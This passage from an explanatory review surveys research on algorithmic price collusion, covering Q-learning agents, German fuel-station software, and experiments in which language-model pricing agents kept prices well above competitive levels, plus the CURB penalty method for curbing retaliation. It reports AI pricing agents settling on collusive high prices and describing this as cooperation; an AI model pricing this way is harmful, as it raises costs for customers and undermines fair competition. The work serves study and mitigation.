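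Learned punishment fits this pattern, since both stations have to respond to undercutting and learning to do so takes time. After both had adopted the software, a station was 18 percentage points more likely to follow its rival's price cut within five minutes, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A price cut that the rival matches that quickly wins few customers. In markets without the software, the station that was usually more expensive undercut the other on about 10 per cent of days, and this practically stopped after both adopted it.

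However, stations began to follow price cuts more often in the first six months, when margins had hardly changed. The software may simply have reacted faster or come with a rule for matching lower prices. The study also measured whether a station followed a rival's price rise, not whether it responded by cutting its own price, as the simulated Q-learners did. The data therefore cannot show whether the stations' software punishes in the same indiscriminate way.

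Assad and colleagues argue that the algorithms had not merely failed to learn to compete, because margins would then have been high from the beginning and perhaps fallen later. This holds for algorithms that start with inflated estimates or random prices. But according to Clark and Ershov, the stations' software first trains on past prices and sales, so it may start near the old margins and drift upwards. Correlated learning could produce such a drift, and it too would normally require learning software at both stations.

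Another possibility is that two stations use the same company's software, which might coordinate their prices without either program having learned to punish. Clark and Ershov propose that authorities take a census of the software, because the price data do not show which program a station uses.

If payoffs and noise select the outcome, rises should be larger where a station loses less when a rival undercuts it. Testing this would require knowing how many customers each station loses to a cheaper rival, which cannot be inferred from margins alone.

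### Higher prices from unequal speed

Prices can also rise without learning or punishment if one seller can change its price faster than another. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay analyse this case in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023). The market that Hansen, Misra and Pai used for their bandit algorithms, where the one-shot Nash price is 0.40, illustrates why prices rise.

Suppose one seller sets its price once a week and the other changes its price many times a day. The fast seller always charges the price that earns it the most given the slow seller's current price, which is 0.267 plus a third of the slow seller's price. The slow seller knows that if it charges more, the fast one will too, so it earns the most by charging 0.457. The fast seller responds with 0.419.

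Both prices are above the Nash price. The slow seller's profit rises from 0.144 to 0.146 and the fast seller's from 0.144 to 0.158. The fast seller would follow a price cut, but only because that immediately raises its own profit, so this is not collusion in the strict sense. It is not spurious collusion either, because neither seller has overlooked a better price.

In this model, prices should rise most when only one seller has the faster software. The German data show the opposite, and Assad and colleagues found no significant change in the margins of stations when only their rival had adopted the software. This may be a weak test, because stations without the software already changed their prices several times a day. Assad and colleagues think the model fits some other markets better, such as the one for cold medicine.

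### How language models differ from Q-learners

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text before any seller uses it. In the pricing experiments, the model receives written instructions and a record of recent prices and profits, then replies with a price. Its internal settings do not change while it sells. It has no table of Q-values and no fading exploration rate, so neither lock-in nor coupling can happen in the form described for Q-learners. It can still settle too early on a price it happened to try first.

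Most of these models can see past prices and are told to maximise long-run profit. Under these conditions, the folk theorem allows many outcomes, including high prices, but doesn't explain why the models reach one rather than another. The theory is also hard to apply exactly. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) bases its predictions for pricing agents on how patient they are, but a language model has no built-in discount factor (δ), the theory's measure of patience.

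Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer ran the first experiment of this kind in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), to test whether modern AI systems would collude without the long training that Q-learners need (*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, 2026). According to the summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), two agents using OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods in the market of Calvano and colleagues. Each could read recent prices and its own short notes. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, although how far depended on seemingly harmless wording in the instructions. The agents often wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid price wars.

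If prices change hourly, 300 periods last less than two weeks, so the objection that a firm would have to wait decades does not apply to language models.

### Markets with identical and mixed models

Lee extended the experiment to four firms and to models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. Lee used the cheapest version of each, with as little written reasoning as possible, so the ranking may not hold for stronger models. The instructions did not mention rivals' strategies or coordination. With four firms, the one-shot Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Lee ran each combination 20 times, with 200 periods per run, and measured the last 50 periods. Lee counted a run as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 periods.

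| Firms in the market | Average price | Profit gain | Settled runs | Profit gain by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 | |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 | |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 | |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 | |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 | Claude 95%, Gemini 88% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 | DeepSeek 87%, Gemini 59% |
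| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 | DeepSeek 39%, Claude 27% |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 35% | 1 | Gemini 52%, GPT 17% |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −4% | 3 | Claude 25%, GPT −32% |
| Two DeepSeek, two GPT | 1.55 | −11% | 2 | DeepSeek 26%, GPT −48% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 | Claude 16%, DeepSeek 12%, Gemini 9%, GPT −29% |

The four GPT firms earned less than the competitive profit because their prices were too high. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices drifted well above the monopoly level and many customers stopped buying. A low profit gain can therefore occur with high prices.

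The opening price seems to have some of the same effect as a Q-learner's starting values. Every Gemini firm opened at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for up to about 30 periods and mostly stayed level after that. In four of the runs with only Gemini firms, the price settled at 3.00. By the demand formula, each firm earned about 0.03 a period at that price, but could have earned about 0.46 by cutting its own price to 2.05. The firms' notes described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

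Punishment does not explain the settled prices well. In the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude firms answered about half of new undercuts by lowering their own price in the next period. After that, Gemini firms did so only 22 per cent of the time and Claude firms 18 per cent. Lee did not force firms to make large price cuts, and many of the undercuts were probably small, so a large one might have brought a stronger response. But pricing below a partner was clearly profitable. In the markets of Gemini and DeepSeek, the DeepSeek firms charged 1.79 on average and the Gemini firms 1.85, and this six-cent difference gave the DeepSeek firms much larger profits.

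The firms' notes do not support the idea that fear of price wars keeps prices high, either. DeepSeek's notes mentioned price wars in 53 per cent of periods and Claude's in 4 per cent, yet prices were much higher in Claude's markets. A model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones, so this is weak evidence.

In the mixed pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. When one firm of each kind competed, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek. Lee compares Gemini to a price leader, a firm that keeps the market price high while its rivals charge a little less and take more of the customers. The slow seller in the example above is in a similar position.

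Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average profit gain was 31 per cent in mixed markets and 40 per cent in markets where every seller used the same model, a difference that could be due to chance. Only the market with all four models showed a fairly clear reduction. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), whose work Lee reviews, also found that pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model when choosing quantities.

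High prices among language models therefore do not depend on identical programs or on long experience with a particular partner, whereas for Q-learners they largely depended on such experience. The models may still treat similar prices as reasonable, since different companies probably train them on much of the same text.

### What the model can see

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that prices also depend on what information a seller gives its model. In the paper's main market, two firms sell an identical product and the cheaper one gets all the customers. Models that set a price every period after reading a full record, including the rival's prices, could keep prices high. Models that read only a summary of past results, and chose probabilities for a range of prices every 25 or 50 periods, ended with prices near the competitive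 level.

To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market where firms sold somewhat different products. Prices stayed high when the model chose probabilities instead of a single price. Prices fell most when the model could not see the rival's prices and when it saw a summary instead of the full record. Each version had only five runs and the results varied widely, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

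Hiding the rival's prices from a language model should lower prices if punishment sustains them, because the model can no longer see an undercut. But it also leaves the model with no price to copy, and copying alone can raise prices. In one run, the rival raised its price one step after every period with a sale and lowered it one step after every period without one. The language model matched the rival's price from the third period on. This split the customers between them, which counted as a sale under the rival's rule, so the rival kept raising its price. In period 21, both prices reached the highest level allowed.

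High prices were harder to sustain against a rival that could work out what other prices would have earned. In another run, such a rival consistently priced one or two steps below the language model and earned 71 per cent of the total profit over 300 periods. The language model kept its high price for about 200 periods before abandoning it, much longer than a firm that relied on punishment would have waited to respond.

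### Changing one thing at a time

The explanations imply different ways to lower prices, so interventions can also test them:

| Change | Should lower prices if the cause is | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Remove retaliation | Learned punishment | Q-learners' prices fall part of the way |
| Change partners | Strategies specific to a partner | Q-learners' prices collapse, but language models price high with partners they have never met |
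| Keep exploration going | Too little exploration, or cooperation too fragile to survive noise | Cooperation falls in riskier games and rises in the safest |
| Update every price at once | Mistaken or correlated estimates | Prices become competitive without memory and patience, but stay high with both |

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) tested the first of these changes in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*. They trained pairs of Q-learners in Calvano and colleagues' market using CURB, a method that adds two things to ordinary Q-learning.

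One is a penalty for responding to the rival. The program looks at the last 500 periods and compares the prices the algorithm charged after its rival had priced low with those it charged after its rival had priced high. "Low" means below the rival's recent median price. The difference is

The measure is half the sum, over all prices, of the absolute difference between the share of periods at that price after a low rival price and the share after a high one.

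The difference is 0 if the algorithm ignores its rival and 1 if it never charges the same price in both cases. The program multiplies it by a number λ and subtracts the result from the algorithm's profit, measured as a fraction of the monopoly profit. With λ = 0.2, an algorithm that always charged 1.55 after a low price and 1.78 after a high one would lose a fifth of the monopoly profit in every period.

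The other addition is a set of invented experiences. Every 100 periods, the algorithm updates its table as if it had undercut five times while its rival kept its price high.

Without the penalty or the invented experiences, the average profit gain was 88 per cent. With both, it was 0.3 per cent at λ = 0.2 and 0.2 per cent at λ = 0.5. At λ = 0.2, the penalty alone lowered profits only partway, and the invented experiences alone had almost no effect. The full method also greatly reduced profits when neural networks replaced the tables.

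The effect of the penalty alone suggests that responses to the rival help keep prices high. But the penalty also discourages responses that have nothing to do with punishment. For example, when two algorithms' learning is correlated, each one's prices tend to vary with its rival's recent prices, so the penalty could disrupt that correlation too.

Part of the high profit remained under the penalty alone. Some pairs may have priced high without any threat, or the penalty may have been too small to remove all retaliation. Sivachandran and Paleja found that rivals stopped responding to a forced undercut under the penalty alone, but they ran that test at λ = 0.5, not 0.2.

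The invented experiences did not lower prices on their own. They should have if the algorithms had merely failed to notice that undercutting was profitable, so the result is evidence against the simplest version of that explanation. Real retaliation would explain the result, because an algorithm that tried undercutting would soon learn that it was unprofitable. But each invented experience covers only one period, so a low estimate of later profits could still keep the algorithm from undercutting, as with synchronous updating.

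Sivachandran and Paleja also prove that a large enough penalty leaves no equilibrium in which punishment sustains high prices. The proof requires λ to exceed the difference between the highest and lowest possible profit, which is roughly one monopoly profit in this market. The experiments used at most half that, so the theorem does not explain their success. The theorem also does not rule out two algorithms ignoring each other and both charging the monopoly price, which is why the method includes the invented experiences.
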